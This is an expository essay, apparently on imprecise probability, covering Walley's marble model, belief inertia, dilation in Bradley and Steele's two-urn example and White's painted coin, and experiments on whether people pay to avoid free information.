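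The agent has no evidence about the bag that favours *s* = 2 over *s* = 5, yet the choice commits it to definite opinions. For example, every member of Walley's set gives a probability of more than 1/(*s* + 1) that the first two marbles match in colour. With *s* = 2 that is more than 1/3, even if the bag could hold a thousand colours. This is a substantial opinion for an agent that claims to know nothing about the bag, so Bernard speaks of "near-ignorance". The agent has no opinion about which colour will come first, but it already expects colours to repeat, and that expectation lets it learn from a draw.

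The range for the next marble can be narrow while the range for another question about the bag is still wide. Suppose 100 draws produce no reds and *s* = 1. The probability that the next marble is red is then at most 1/101. But the probability that red makes up more than one marble in a thousand still ranges from 0 to 0.90, because a hundred draws would usually miss a colour that makes up only about one marble in a thousand.

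### Drawing until the range clears the break-even probability

Walley's model is part of robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger defines in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The prior is the input that causes most concern. Picard and Vander Wiel complain in *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions* that treating a rough prior as exact gives results whose apparent precision is highly misleading. A robust analysis instead uses a class of priors and reports the lowest and highest answers they give.

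Ruggeri (2018), in *Bayesian Robustness*, recommends that a statistician who finds a large range should narrow the class of priors, collect new data, or do both. In an example he takes from Berger and Anthony O'Hagan, an expert states the probability that an unknown quantity lies in each of six intervals. After a measurement of 1.5, the probability that the quantity is between 0 and 1 could be anything from 0.21 to 0.60, because the expert hasn't described how the probability is spread within each interval. If the expert can add that the distribution has a single peak, the range shrinks to 0.32–0.45 without any new measurement.

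Whether the choice of prior matters also depends on the data. In another of Berger's examples, an expert thinks a quantity is as likely to be positive as negative and has an even chance of lying between −1 and 1. A normal distribution fits this opinion, and so does a Cauchy distribution, which gives more probability to extreme values. If a measurement is 1, the estimate is 0.69 with the normal prior and 0.52 with the Cauchy prior. If it is 10, the estimates are 6.87 and 9.80.

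To make a decision, an agent needs its whole range of probabilities to lie on one side of the break-even probability, which may happen while the range is still wide. In the forum post *Bayesian Inference with Partially Specified Priors*, someone has eaten an unknown berry, and a test that is 99.9% accurate reports that the plant is toxic. The person wastes time wondering whether the prior probability was 2.8% or 2.9%. Any prior above 0.1% leads to a probability of poisoning above 50%. The range from 50% to 100% is wide, but every value in it is a reason to see a doctor.

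This suggests a sampling rule. If the range straddles the break-even probability, acting is better at some probabilities in the range and declining is better at others, so the agent gets more data or thinks harder about the prior. Once the range lies entirely on one side, the agent acts or declines accordingly.

Suppose the bag holds only red and blue marbles, and the agent can bet 1 at even odds on the colour of the next marble, so the break-even probability is 1/2. With *s* = 2, the lower end of the range for red is *n*/(*N* + 2), which exceeds 1/2 only if the agent has drawn over 2 more reds than blues. At a lead of exactly 2, the range starts at 1/2, so the agent keeps drawing until one colour leads by 3.

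If red's true share is 0.6, the agent picks the more common colour about 77% of the time. Swapping the colours in any series of draws that ends with red ahead by 3 gives a series that ends with blue ahead by 3, which is less likely by a factor of (0.6/0.4)³, or 27/8. Red therefore wins 27 times out of 35. Red's average lead when the agent stops is 3 × (0.77 − 0.23), or about 1.63. Each draw adds 0.2 to that lead on average, so the agent makes about 8.1 draws on average.

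| True share of the more common colour | Average number of draws | How often the agent picks that colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equal shares) | 9.0 | – |
| 0.51 | 9.0 | 53% |
| 0.55 | 8.8 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 8.1 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 93% |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 99.9% |

If 60% of the marbles were one colour, an agent that always drew nine and bet on the colour it drew most often would be right only 73% of the time. The rule is right more often, with fewer draws, because it stops early when the evidence is lopsided.

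But it puts no limit on the error rate, which approaches 50% as the shares become equal. If they are exactly equal, the agent still eventually reaches a verdict, after 9 draws on average. A quarter of the time it stops after three marbles of the same colour, with a range for that colour of 0.6 to 1. Every member of its set then gives a positive expected value to a bet that is actually worth nothing.

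Errors are less common than this under the priors in the set. Under the uniform prior, for example, the rule picks the less common colour only about 11% of the time, because that prior puts most of its weight on lopsided bags. Changing *s* also changes the error rate, because for a whole number *s* the agent has to wait for a lead of *s* + 1. With *s* = 9, it picks the right colour 98% of the time when that colour's share is 0.6, but needs about 48 draws on average, or 100 if the shares are equal. Walley and Bernard didn't choose *s* with error rates of this kind in mind.

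The rule also ignores the cost of drawing. When the share of red marbles is 0.6, a bet on red is worth 0.2 and a bet on blue loses 0.2, so the agent's eventual bet is worth about 0.11 on average. If each draw costs more than about 0.013, the draws cost more than the bet is worth. The problem is worse at long odds. Suppose a bet on red wins 99 or loses 1, and the bag contains no red marbles. The break-even probability is 0.01, so with *s* = 2 the agent will draw 199 marbles before turning down a bet on which it could lose only 1. To avoid this, the agent would have to weigh the price of each further draw against the possible gain.

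The members of the set also don't always agree that a draw is worth paying for. In the example based on the Abbottabad raid, a test was clearly worth buying if every member put its value above its price. Before the first marble is drawn, no price meets that condition, because some members are almost certain of red and others of blue, and they expect to learn next to nothing. After one marble of each colour, the range is 0.25 to 0.75, and every member would pay up to 1/16 to know the bag's exact contents before betting. So two draws create some agreement about the value of evidence, although the members still disagree about the bet as much as the range allows.

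### Clinical trials

The second data set Walley analysed came from medical trials of two treatments for newborn babies whose heart and lungs were failing. One question was when to end the trials. While a trial continues, each baby's treatment is chosen at random, so continuing is hard to justify once one treatment looks clearly better.

*Using imprecise probabilities to address the questions of inference and decision* (2002) turns this into a procedure. It separates the scientific question of which treatment works better from the next patient's question of whether the evidence so far is good enough to refuse random allocation and ask for one of the treatments. The paper applies the procedure retrospectively to a trial of two drugs for nausea after surgery, ondansetron and droperidol. In computer simulations, the procedure needed fewer patients than conventional designs and was still good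 at detecting real differences. But it often found a difference where there was none, as the marble rule does when the shares are equal.

The paper argues that such errors are irrelevant in some circumstances. This is plausible for the patients in the trial, since someone who insists on one of two equally good drugs loses nothing. Similarly, if the bag holds equal shares of the two colours, an even bet on either loses nothing on average, and the agent has wasted only what it paid for its draws. The errors matter more if hospitals then pay extra for a drug that is no better than the old one.

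Other statisticians use the class of priors more cautiously. *Robust Bayesian methods for monitoring clinical trials* offers the range as an aid to a committee deciding whether to stop a trial early. *Sample Size Determination for Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2006) describes how to choose, in advance, a sample large enough to give some guarantee that the final range will be small. Depending on the problem, the method may also require the lower end of the range to be high enough or the upper end to be low enough.

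### When the range never narrows

An agent that wanted to assume nothing about the bag would include every prior instead of fixing *s*. No amount of drawing would then narrow its range, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

A simple version has only two possible bags, one with 60% red marbles and one with 40%. Let *h* be the probability that the agent has the mostly red bag, and suppose its credal set gives *h* every value between 0 and 1. Each red marble multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each blue marble divides them by 1.5. If the reds lead by *k*, Bayes' rule gives

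new odds = *h* / (1 − *h*) × 1.5ᵏ

A lead of 20 multiplies the odds by about 3,300. But the set has a member that began with odds of 1 to 3,300 and now gives the two bags equal probability. Another began with odds of about 1 to 330,000 and now gives the mostly red bag a probability of 1%. For every probability between 0 and 1, some member now gives *h* that probability, and we can find its starting odds by dividing its current odds by 1.5ᵏ. The range for *h* is therefore still 0 to 1.

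Each of these members would converge on the truth if the draws continued. But however many marbles the agent has drawn, some members respond so slowly to evidence that they need more. The range therefore always straddles the break-even probability, and an agent that followed the sampling rule would go on drawing forever.

The same thing happens when the bag could have any mix. Suppose 1,000 draws give 500 reds. A member that started with 4,900 imaginary reds and 100 imaginary blues now gives red a probability of 5,400/6,000, or 0.9. Walley's model excludes this member because the model allows only *s* imaginary marbles and this member has 5,000.

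James Joyce accepts belief inertia for a coin of unknown bias. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", he writes, as quoted in Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. He argues that learning requires some earlier view about how data should change one's beliefs, which an agent that knows nothing about the coin lacks. His position is consistent, but hard to accept after a thousand tosses that split evenly.

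Vallinder argues that Joyce can't confine the problem to strange coins. Joyce wants the credal set to contain every probability function compatible with the evidence, and before any evidence comes in, very few functions are ruled out. A credence should match a known chance, and perhaps physical symmetry can reveal a chance, but these principles only determine what to believe once one has learnt the chance or the symmetry. They leave the starting range of every uncertain proposition vacuous.

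The agent then has almost no way to narrow the range. To use the symmetry of a coin, it must already believe that the time of day doesn't affect how coins land, and its range for that physical claim is vacuous too. To rely on an expert, it must already believe that the person is an expert. Vallinder concludes that the agent's range for any proposition will be vacuous unless its evidence logically proves or disproves the proposition. The agent would have no opinion on whether a friend who loves spicy food will have an extremely hot curry tonight, even though 0.001 is clearly too low and 0.9 clearly too high.

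### Leaving out the stubborn members

Joyce mentioned a possible repair, though he didn't endorse it. The set could exclude priors that give no probability to some interval of biases, and its starting range could stop short of 0 and 1, such as 0.1 to 0.9. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. For any data and any value within the starting range, some permitted prior ends up at that value. For example, a prior with 35,990 imaginary heads and 4,010 imaginary tails starts by giving heads a probability just under 0.9, which is within the permitted range. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it still gives heads a probability of 0.89.

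Vallinder then suggests that limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails would allow learning. This can't be right, because his own proof still applies. A limit of 9 to 1 in either direction, for example, still allows the member just described. The restriction has to apply to the total number of imaginary tosses, as *s* does.

Walley's fixed *s* therefore solves the problem for the bag of marbles, but it relies on an assumption that the evidence doesn't supply. The solution also fails if the agent has even one chance in a million of misreading a marble's colour. Walley's set contains members that are arbitrarily close to certain that the bag holds no red marbles. A single red marble refutes them if the agent's eyesight is perfect. If the agent can make mistakes, however, misreading could account for every red marble under these members, so the range for the true colour of the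 next marble stays vacuous however many marbles the agent draws. Requiring every member to start between, say, 0.01 and 0.99 restores learning, but the agent then no longer starts from the vacuous range.

Susanna Rinard rejects vacuous starting ranges. She argued in 2013 that they prevent learning and conflict with ordinary comparisons of confidence. An agent with a vacuous range for a claim can't be less confident of the claim than of something with a 99% chance, or more confident of it than of winning a lottery. Rinard's view rules out the most extreme ranges, but an agent that accepts it still has to decide how far from vacuous its range should be.

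In Levi's theory, an agent can also make progress by changing its rule for responding to information. An agent that includes every prior has adopted the most permissive rule possible. Drawing more marbles gives it more information but doesn't change its rule, so it has to adopt a stricter one. Levi thinks such a change needs its own justification, and the marbles can't provide one if each prior leads to a different interpretation of them.

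Vallinder suggests no longer assuming that evidence alone determines the credal set. People could then differ in how far they are willing to go beyond their evidence, and a single exact credence would be mistaken only because it goes too far. This seems the most honest response, but it weakens the argument that ignorance *requires* a set. If an agent may choose *s* = 2 as a matter of taste, a Bayesian can ask why it may not also choose *t* = 1/2, which would give it a single probability function.

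Vallinder's alternative is to add something to the set that can change even when the range doesn't. Gärdenfors and Sahlin weight each member by how well the evidence supports it. Richard Bradley would let the agent be more confident in some ranges than in others, so that after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses it could trust the range 0.48 to 0.52 more than the range 0.6 to 1. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) proposes solving the problem by placing requirements on the set as a whole. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Seamus Bradley (2022) replies that belief inertia doesn't affect a large class of credal sets.

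### Discarding members that predicted badly

One can also change how the agent updates the set. Under a threshold rule, the agent drops any member that gave the latest evidence a probability below some limit, and updates the rest by Bayes' rule. Stubborn members tend to predict badly, so the rule should drop them first.

Vallinder points out that the order of the evidence can then affect the result. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and one member starts with the uniform prior over red's share. If the agent draws red, red and blue, the probabilities of the three draws under this member are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, so the agent drops it after the third. If the same marbles come out in the order blue, red, red, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the agent keeps it. A run of surprising marbles could also leave the agent with no members.

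Comparing members with each other avoids both difficulties. The agent can keep its original set and drop any member that gave all the draws so far less than, say, a tenth of the probability the best member gave them. (Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler have a stricter rule that keeps only the members that predicted best.) With the two possible bags from before, the range for the mostly red bag then changes as follows.

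| Lead of red over blue | Range with every member kept | Range after dropping bad predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 0.13 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |
| 20 | 0 to 1 | 0.997 to 1 |

The agent can now learn, and the sampling rule works again. Vallinder's deeper objection, that the evidence hasn't ruled out the members the agent drops, still applies. A member that began with a 5% probability for the mostly red bag would have reached 75% on its own after a lead of 10, but the agent drops it because it started too low.

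The cut-off of a tenth is also arbitrary, and it determines how long the agent keeps drawing. For an even bet on the next marble, the range no longer includes the break-even point once one colour leads by 8, and the agent then picks the wrong colour just under 4% of the time. With a cut-off of a hundredth, the agent would wait for a lead of 14.

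## Two urns and a coin toss: when evidence widens the range

Each marble narrows the agent's range in Walley's model, but leaves it unchanged for an agent that includes every prior. Evidence can also widen a range, and sometimes the agent knows beforehand that this will happen whatever the evidence turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman described this effect in 1993 and called it dilation.

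In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

If X holds *k* black marbles, Y holds the other 10 − *k*, so the probability of black is

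1/2 × *k*/10 + 1/2 × (10 − *k*)/10 = 1/2

The *k* cancels out, so under every member of the agent's credal set, black has a probability of exactly 1/2 and the bet has an expected value of 1. The agent should therefore take the bet.

Now suppose the agent learns that the coin selected X. A member on which X holds *k* black marbles gives black a probability of *k*/10. Since *k* can be anything from 0 to 10, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet ranges from −1 to 3. The same happens if the agent learns that the coin selected Y.

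Before the agent learned which urn it was, the bet was hedged, because any black marble missing from X had to be in Y. Learning the urn's name removes that hedge. In the weather forecast example, all the members treated the forecast as equally reliable, so it moved their probabilities in the same direction. Here the effect of the evidence depends on how each member divides the black marbles between the urns. Learning "X" raises the probability of black to 1 for a member that puts them all in X, lowers it to 0 for a member that puts them all in Y, and leaves it unchanged for a member that puts five in each.

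### Paying not to know

Suppose the agent can either learn the urn for free before deciding whether to bet, or pay a price δ to decide without learning it. By Good's theorem, an agent with a single probability function has no reason to pay, but an agent that follows the worst-case rule does, as it can see by working backwards. If it learns the urn, the bet will have a lowest expected value of −1, so it will decline and end up with 0. If it pays not to learn it, it will bet, with an expected value of 1 − δ. It will therefore pay any price below 1 to avoid free evidence.

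Bradley and Steele explain this by treating the credal set as a committee. Mrs Black thinks all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White thinks they are all in Y. If Mrs Black could decide alone, she would want to know which urn it was, because she would bet if it was X and decline if it was Y, which is worth 1.5 to her. Mr White would do the reverse and also expect 1.5. A member who puts five black marbles in each urn expects 1 with or without the information. Nobody on the committee thinks the information is bad in itself. But they all know that the committee will decline the bet once it hears the name of either urn, because somebody will object, so they all vote to pay not to hear it.

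Odysseus reasoned this way when he had his crew tie him to the mast, knowing what he would do when he heard the sirens. The main dispute is whether a rational agent should ever have to treat its own later choices as something to predict and guard against.

L. J. Savage thought the value of free evidence was almost obvious, since "the person is free to ignore the observation". Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a common view that information can hurt only in games, where other people react to it. In an example by Martin Osborne, two players who don't know which of two states they are in can each expect a payoff of 2. If the second player learns the state and the first knows that she has, the first switches to a safer strategy, which leaves her with at most 1.5. Osborne held that this can't happen to someone deciding alone. Wheeler disagrees, partly because of dilation.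 In the two-urn case, the agent's later self takes the role of the other player.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published a similar problem in 2008, in which an agent using the worst-case rule expects 0.10 without the result of a coin toss and 0.05 with it. The two urns produce the same values when the agent chooses between a sure 0.05 and a bet that wins 0.6 if the marble is black and loses 0.4 if it is white. The bet is worth 0.10 under every member without the coin result, but anything from −0.4 to 0.6 with it, depending on the member.

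| Rule | Choice without the coin result | Choice with the coin result | May the agent refuse to hear the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Bet | Sure 0.05 | It must, and will pay up to 0.05 to do so |
| Maximality | Bet | Either | It may |
| E-admissibility alone | Bet | Either | It may |
| E-admissibility, then Levi's security rule | Bet | Sure 0.05 | It must, and will pay up to 0.05 to do so |

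The last row is awkward for Levi. His security rule led an agent that looks ahead to accept both of Elga's bets. Here the same rule makes the agent later choose the sure 0.05, so it can foresee that hearing the coin result will lower its payoff by 0.05 on average. Without the security rule, the agent need not refuse to hear the result, but it may turn down both of Elga's bets.

### The painted coin

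The philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue that credal sets are irrational even for an agent that never bets. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) describes his example. Jack has a coin that the agent knows is fair. He knows whether some claim A is true, but the agent has no idea. Jack paints over both sides so that the agent can't tell heads from tails, then labels one side "A" and the other "not A", with the true label on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "A" facing up.

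The coin has landed heads if A is true and tails if A is false, so the agent's credence in heads must now equal its credence in A. For each member of the credal set, Bayes' rule gives

P(heads | "A" is up) = P(A)  and  P(heads | "not A" is up) = 1 − P(A)

Before the toss, the agent's range for heads is a single value, 1/2. If its range for A is vacuous, its range for heads becomes vacuous too, whichever label it sees.

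White objects that this conflicts with the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen introduced. Roughly, the principle requires an agent to already have any credence it expects to have after learning more. If someone is certain that tomorrow's forecast will make her 80% confident of rain, she should be 80% confident now. White's agent is certain that its range for heads will soon be vacuous. By the same principle, its range should be vacuous already, even though it knows the coin is fair. An agent with a credence of 1/2 in A never has this problem, because its credence in heads stays at 1/2.

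James Joyce replies that the agent learns from the label that heads and A are either both true or both false. A known chance should fix a credence only while the agent has no other evidence about how the toss came out, and the label is such evidence. The agent doesn't know how to read this evidence because it knows nothing about A, so its ignorance about A makes it ignorant about heads too.

In *Demystifying Dilation* (2014), Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler question White's impression that the label is irrelevant to heads. They note that dilation can't occur if the agent knows that the label and the toss are independent. In White's case, "A" has a probability of 1/2 of landing face up according to every member, so independence would require the probability of "heads, with 'A' up" to be 1/4. That probability is actually P(A)/2, which equals 1/4 only if P(A) is 1/2. If P(A) is 0.9,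 seeing "A" is strong evidence of heads, and if P(A) is 0.1, it is strong evidence of tails. Calling the label irrelevant therefore assumes that P(A) is 1/2, which begs the question against an agent that has no opinion about A.

Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that the story would be surprising even without credal sets. It links heads to A by an "if and only if", and people have poor intuitions about such claims. For example, someone who is 90% sure of A must become 90% sure of heads on seeing "A" and 90% sure of tails on seeing "not A". This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning with exact numbers, though it feels odd to learn so much about a fair coin from a label.

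These replies adequately defend dilation as a change of opinion and suggest what is wrong with White's use of reflection. The two labels leave the agent with the same range for heads but different opinions. After "A", it regards a bet on heads and a bet on A as the same bet, and after "not A", as opposite bets. A principle based only on the range misses this difference. But none of the replies helps an agent that has a profitable bet on black and is about to hear the name of an urn.

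### What a width of zero can hide

If dilation is legitimate, the width of a range can't measure how little an agent knows. When the agent in the two-urn case learns that the coin selected X, it forgets nothing and gains a relevant fact. Yet its range for black widens from a single value, as it would have for a laboratory-tested coin, to the vacuous range, as it would have for an untested one.

The agent didn't know what was in X before it heard the name either, so its range for "black, if the coin selects X" already ran from 0 to 1. The range for black alone had no width because the agent's ignorance about X and about Y cancelled out. A narrow range for one proposition may therefore come from plenty of evidence or from a lucky symmetry, and we can't tell which from the range alone.

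For the same reason, the agent can't use the width to decide whether to gather data. Suppose someone can also tell the agent how many black marbles each urn holds. The possibilities for the bet that wins 3 or loses 1 are as follows.

| What the agent learns before betting | Range for black afterwards | Lowest expected value of the plan, under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
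| The contents of both urns | 0.5 | 1 |
| Which urn the coin selected | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Both facts | A single value between 0 and 1 | 1 |

With both facts, the agent knows the chance of black and bets if the selected urn holds at least three black marbles. Across the members, the value of this ranges from 1, if the marbles are split fairly evenly, to 1.5, if one urn holds all the black ones. So learning both facts adds up to 0.5 under some members and lowers the value under none, even though the range for black starts with no width. An agent that sampled only while its range was wide would never ask for either fact.

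The table also suggests that after dilation, an agent who can still look inside the urn should do so. Hearing "X" harms the agent only because it doesn't also learn what the urn contains. If it can look, the wide range is a step toward a well-informed bet. But a wide range isn't always a reason to gather more data. If nobody can open the urn, the agent still has to choose, and hearing "X" has made its choice harder.

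### Permitting refusal without requiring it

Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to be *required* to pay to avoid free evidence. They defend a version of maximality that avoids this requirement. The difficulty for such a rule is that after learning the urn, the agent may either bet or decline, so it can't say in advance what learning will lead to. Bradley and Steele keep all the possibilities open. For Mrs Black, who thinks that X holds only black marbles and Y only white ones, they come out like this:

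| If the urn is X | If the urn is Y | Expected value to Mrs Black |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Decline | 1.5 |
| Bet | Bet | 1 |
| Decline | Decline | 0 |
| Decline | Bet | −0.5 |

On their rule, one option excludes another only if, under every member, its worst possible value is higher than the other's best. Paying δ to stay ignorant is worth 1 − δ, which lies between −0.5 and 1.5 when δ is small. So neither option excludes the other, and the agent may choose either.

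They prove that learning free evidence is always permissible under this rule. For any probability function in the agent's set, some act has the highest expected value after each possible result. Maximality never forbids such an act, so the agent might choose one whichever result occurs. If the agent would do so, then by Good's theorem learning has at least as much expected value, according to that function, as deciding now. The best possible value of learning is therefore never below the value of deciding now, so the option of refusing the evidence can't rule out learning.

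The result is weaker than it may seem, because the rule still permits paying not to learn at any price below 1.5, as Bradley and Steele mention in a footnote. An agent could therefore pay 1.2 to protect a bet worth 1 and end up with −0.2, when it could have learnt which urn it was for free, declined the bet and ended up with 0. The rule allows this because, according to Mrs Black, the agent might decline the good urn and bet on the bad one. An agent with any confidence in its later choices would want a stricter rule.

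Bradley and Steele argue that every plausible decision rule for credal sets sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid information. Their argument concerns two principles of standard decision theory. The first is that an agent can rank all its options. The second, independence, is that an agent who prefers one option to another should still prefer it if some event would replace both with the same prize. The worst-case rule ranks all options but violates independence, and agents that do this sometimes have to pay to avoid information. Maximality violates the ranking principle instead, so it permits such payments but never requires them.

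Agents with a single probability function have the same trouble when they violate independence. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives an example with two lotteries and three possible states. It uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes.

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
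| First lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

A cautious agent in Ye's example values the first lottery at 0.28 and the second at 0.14, so it prefers the first. If it learns that state 3 is false, it values them at 1.11 and 1.22 and switches to the second. If it learns that state 3 is true, both pay 0. Learning whether state 3 is true would lead it to choose the second lottery, which it currently likes less, so it would rather not know, even if the evidence is free. Credal sets cause this problem only in combination with a decision rule, and some rules cause it even when, as here, the agent has exact probabilities for everything.

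### Deferring to a better-informed self

Molinari accepts that agents with credal sets may pay to avoid evidence, but looks for another sense in which they value it. He proposes that an agent values evidence if it treats its better-informed self as an expert. White's case appears to rule this out, but only if deferring to an expert means matching the expert's range for each proposition.

Molinari's own principle, Strong Total Trust, is about bets. A bet is desirable if it has a positive expected value under every member of the credal set. An agent trusts an expert in this sense if it finds a bet desirable whenever it supposes that the expert does. Molinari proves that an agent that updates member by member always trusts its informed self. If a bet has a positive expected value under every member after each of several possible results, averaging over those results keeps the value positive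 under every member. The bet is therefore also desirable on the supposition that one of those results will occur.

Dilation doesn't conflict with this principle. After hearing an urn's name, the informed self finds neither the bet on black nor the opposite bet desirable, so the principle requires nothing of the agent. This also limits the principle's usefulness, since an agent may trust its informed self completely and still pay not to hear the name.

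A rival principle, which Moss named Identity Reflection, requires the agent to adopt the expert's entire credal set on the supposition that the expert has it. White's case is not a counterexample to this principle either, since the two labels lead to different sets with the same range for heads. Molinari objects that the principle rules out deferring to a modest expert. Suppose there are three possibilities, in each of which a different scientist is the most accurate. Each scientist gives 0.8 to the possibility in which she is the most accurate and 0.1 to each of the others. If the agent supposes that the first scientist is the most accurate, it can work out that the first possibility is true, so it must give that possibility a credence of 1, not her 0.8. Strong Total Trust does let an agent defer to whichever scientist is the most accurate.

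Molinari also shows that his principle is equivalent to a claim about choices between two options, one of which is the default. Suppose a black box contains the other option if the agent's informed self definitely prefers it, and the default otherwise. An agent that trusts its informed self strictly prefers the box to the default whenever there is some chance that the box contains the other option.

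This suggests a practical policy that Molinari doesn't spell out. The agent picks an option before learning anything, and switches afterwards only if every updated member favours another. In the two-urn case, it picks the bet. After it hears "X" or "Y", the members don't all favour declining, so it still bets and is no worse off for having learned. If it learns both the urn and the contents, and the urn holds fewer than three black marbles, every member favours declining, so it declines. Under every member, an agent with this policy does at least as well by learning as by not learning.

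### Sticking to the plan

Ye, whose paper is forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument. A free experiment gives an agent more plans to choose from without removing any. Without a weather forecast, someone can plan to take an umbrella or to leave it at home. If they will see a forecast first, they can also plan to take the umbrella only if the forecast is for rain, or only if it isn't. Ye concludes that more evidence is always at least as good as less, provided the agent is certain to follow whichever available plan looks best in advance.

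The agent has four plans in the two-urn case. Always betting is worth 1, never betting is worth 0, and betting only on X, or only on Y, is worth anything from −0.5 to 1.5. The worst-case rule selects always betting. An agent that follows this plan can hear the name of the urn without loss, so it has no reason to pay to avoid hearing it. Ye's argument doesn't depend on how the agent ranks plans, so it also applies to Buchak's theory. Unlike Good's theorem, the argument covers a choice between two free experiments, such as a more reliable and a less reliable forecast.

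The proviso carries most of the weight, though. Once the agent has heard "X", the bet has a lowest expected value of −1, and the worst-case rule favours declining. To follow the plan, the agent has to act against the rule that it would apply if it met this choice for the first time. Bradley and Steele's agent can't promise to do that. It has to predict what its later self will prefer, as Odysseus did. (Nilanjan Das takes another approach, as Ye reports, by proposing a particular decision rule for credal sets and claiming only that free evidence is valuable to agents that use it.)

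In the two-urn case, following the plan seems more reasonable than declining. An agent that declines after hearing "X" would also have declined after hearing "Y", so it can't justify declining by what it learnt about the urn. Odysseus had better grounds for distrusting himself, because the sirens were going to drive him mad, whereas the agent with the urns will remain sane and remember why it made its plan. Following through is harder to defend when the agent didn't foresee the news, because it made its plan without that news in mind.

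### Do people refuse free information?

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, tested whether people behave like the agent that pays to stay ignorant. Each urn held five green balls numbered 1, five blue balls numbered 2, and eleven others in an unknown mix of green balls numbered 3 and blue balls numbered 4. Participants could bet either that a randomly drawn ball was numbered 1 or 2, or that it was numbered 3 or 4. They made this choice for one urn without knowing the ball's colour, and for an identical urn after learning it.

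| Bet | Chance of winning, colour unknown | Chance of winning, colour known |
|---|---|---|
| Number is 1 or 2 | 0.48 | 0.31 to 1 |
| Number is 3 or 4 | 0.52 | 0 to 0.69 |

Learning the colour has the same effect as learning the name of the urn in Bradley and Steele's case. A bet on 3 or 4 is hedged against the unknown mix, because a ball that isn't a green 3 must be a blue 4. Knowing the colour removes the hedge and widens the range.

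A bet made without knowing the colour paid €10 if it won and €4 if it lost. A bet made knowing the colour paid 50 cents more in each case. Participants then chose which of their two bets to keep. Someone who considers the two colours equally likely among the eleven balls assigns a 0.52 chance to winning a bet on 3 or 4, whether or not they know the colour, so they should keep the informed bet and collect the extra 50 cents. Under the worst-case rule, the uninformed bet is worth about €7.14, while the best of the informed bets has a lowest expected value of about €6.38, so an agent using that rule will keep the uninformed bet and give up the 50 cents.

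Kops and Pasichnichenko found that 62% of participants showed an aversion to information, which was significantly correlated with ambiguity aversion. Their interpretation relies on people treating the colours alike. A participant who suspected that the eleven balls were mostly green might reasonably have disliked hearing "blue", so the experimenters used a questionnaire to check what people believed about the urns. In the journal version, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* (2023), Pasichnichenko and Kops report that a dislike of complexity can't account for the results.

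Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, got a different answer from 91 Princeton students. The students valued a $20 bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with a known 50/50 mix. They also valued such a bet after a computer message reported the ball's colour. The message gave either the true colour or the opposite one, depending on a chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mix. This is close to White's painted coin, with the message as the label and "the message is true" as claim A. If members of the credal set assign different probabilities to the message being true, either message dilates the range around 1/2. Ambiguity-averse students should then value the bet less and be willing to pay not to hear the message.

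Shishkin and Ortoleva sorted the 89 students with usable answers by whether they valued a bet on a known mix more or less than a bet on an unknown mix.

| | Ambiguity-averse (35 students) | Neutral (37) | Ambiguity-seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered their valuation after the message | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Gave exactly the same valuation | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Raised their valuation | 11% | 30% | 59% |

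Most of the ambiguity-averse students didn't react to the message. The more strongly averse among them didn't react more than the others, once two students with very unusual answers were excluded. When Shishkin and Ortoleva let the students pay to receive the message or to avoid it, 51% of the averse students valued it at about zero and 37% gave it a negative value. So about a third of this group, only about a dozen of 35 students, behaved as the worst-case rule with member-by-member updating predicts.

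Most of the ambiguity-seeking students raised their valuations, so the students weren't ignoring everything the computer told them. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may disregard a message when it could only make them worse off. Alternatively, people may form the best plan in advance and carry it out, as Ye recommends. An ambiguity-averse person would plan to treat the bet as an even chance whatever the message, while an ambiguity-seeking person would plan to use the message.

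The two experiments differ in how easy it is to disregard the information. Someone who ignores a message that may be a lie still has an even bet on the original 50/50 urn. But the colour of the ball is a fact, and once participants know that the ball is green, they may find it hard to keep counting the blue balls among their chances, even though a bet on 3 or 4 would serve them as well as before. Pasichnichenko and Kops report that information of doubtful reliability doesn't reproduce their result, which fits this explanation. Among other differences in design, Kops and Pasichnichenko made people choose directly between an informed and an uninformed bet, whereas Shishkin and Ortoleva had them price each bet separately. A direct comparison may make the missing hedge more noticeable.

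## A search for proof: how long to keep looking

When evidence takes money, time or effort to gather, an agent usually has to decide repeatedly whether to continue. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this problem in the 1940s. In his version, someone choosing between two hypotheses can keep gathering evidence or stop and accept one of them for good. His solution was to continue until the evidence reaches one of two limits. Drawing marbles until one colour leads by 3 is an example of such a rule.

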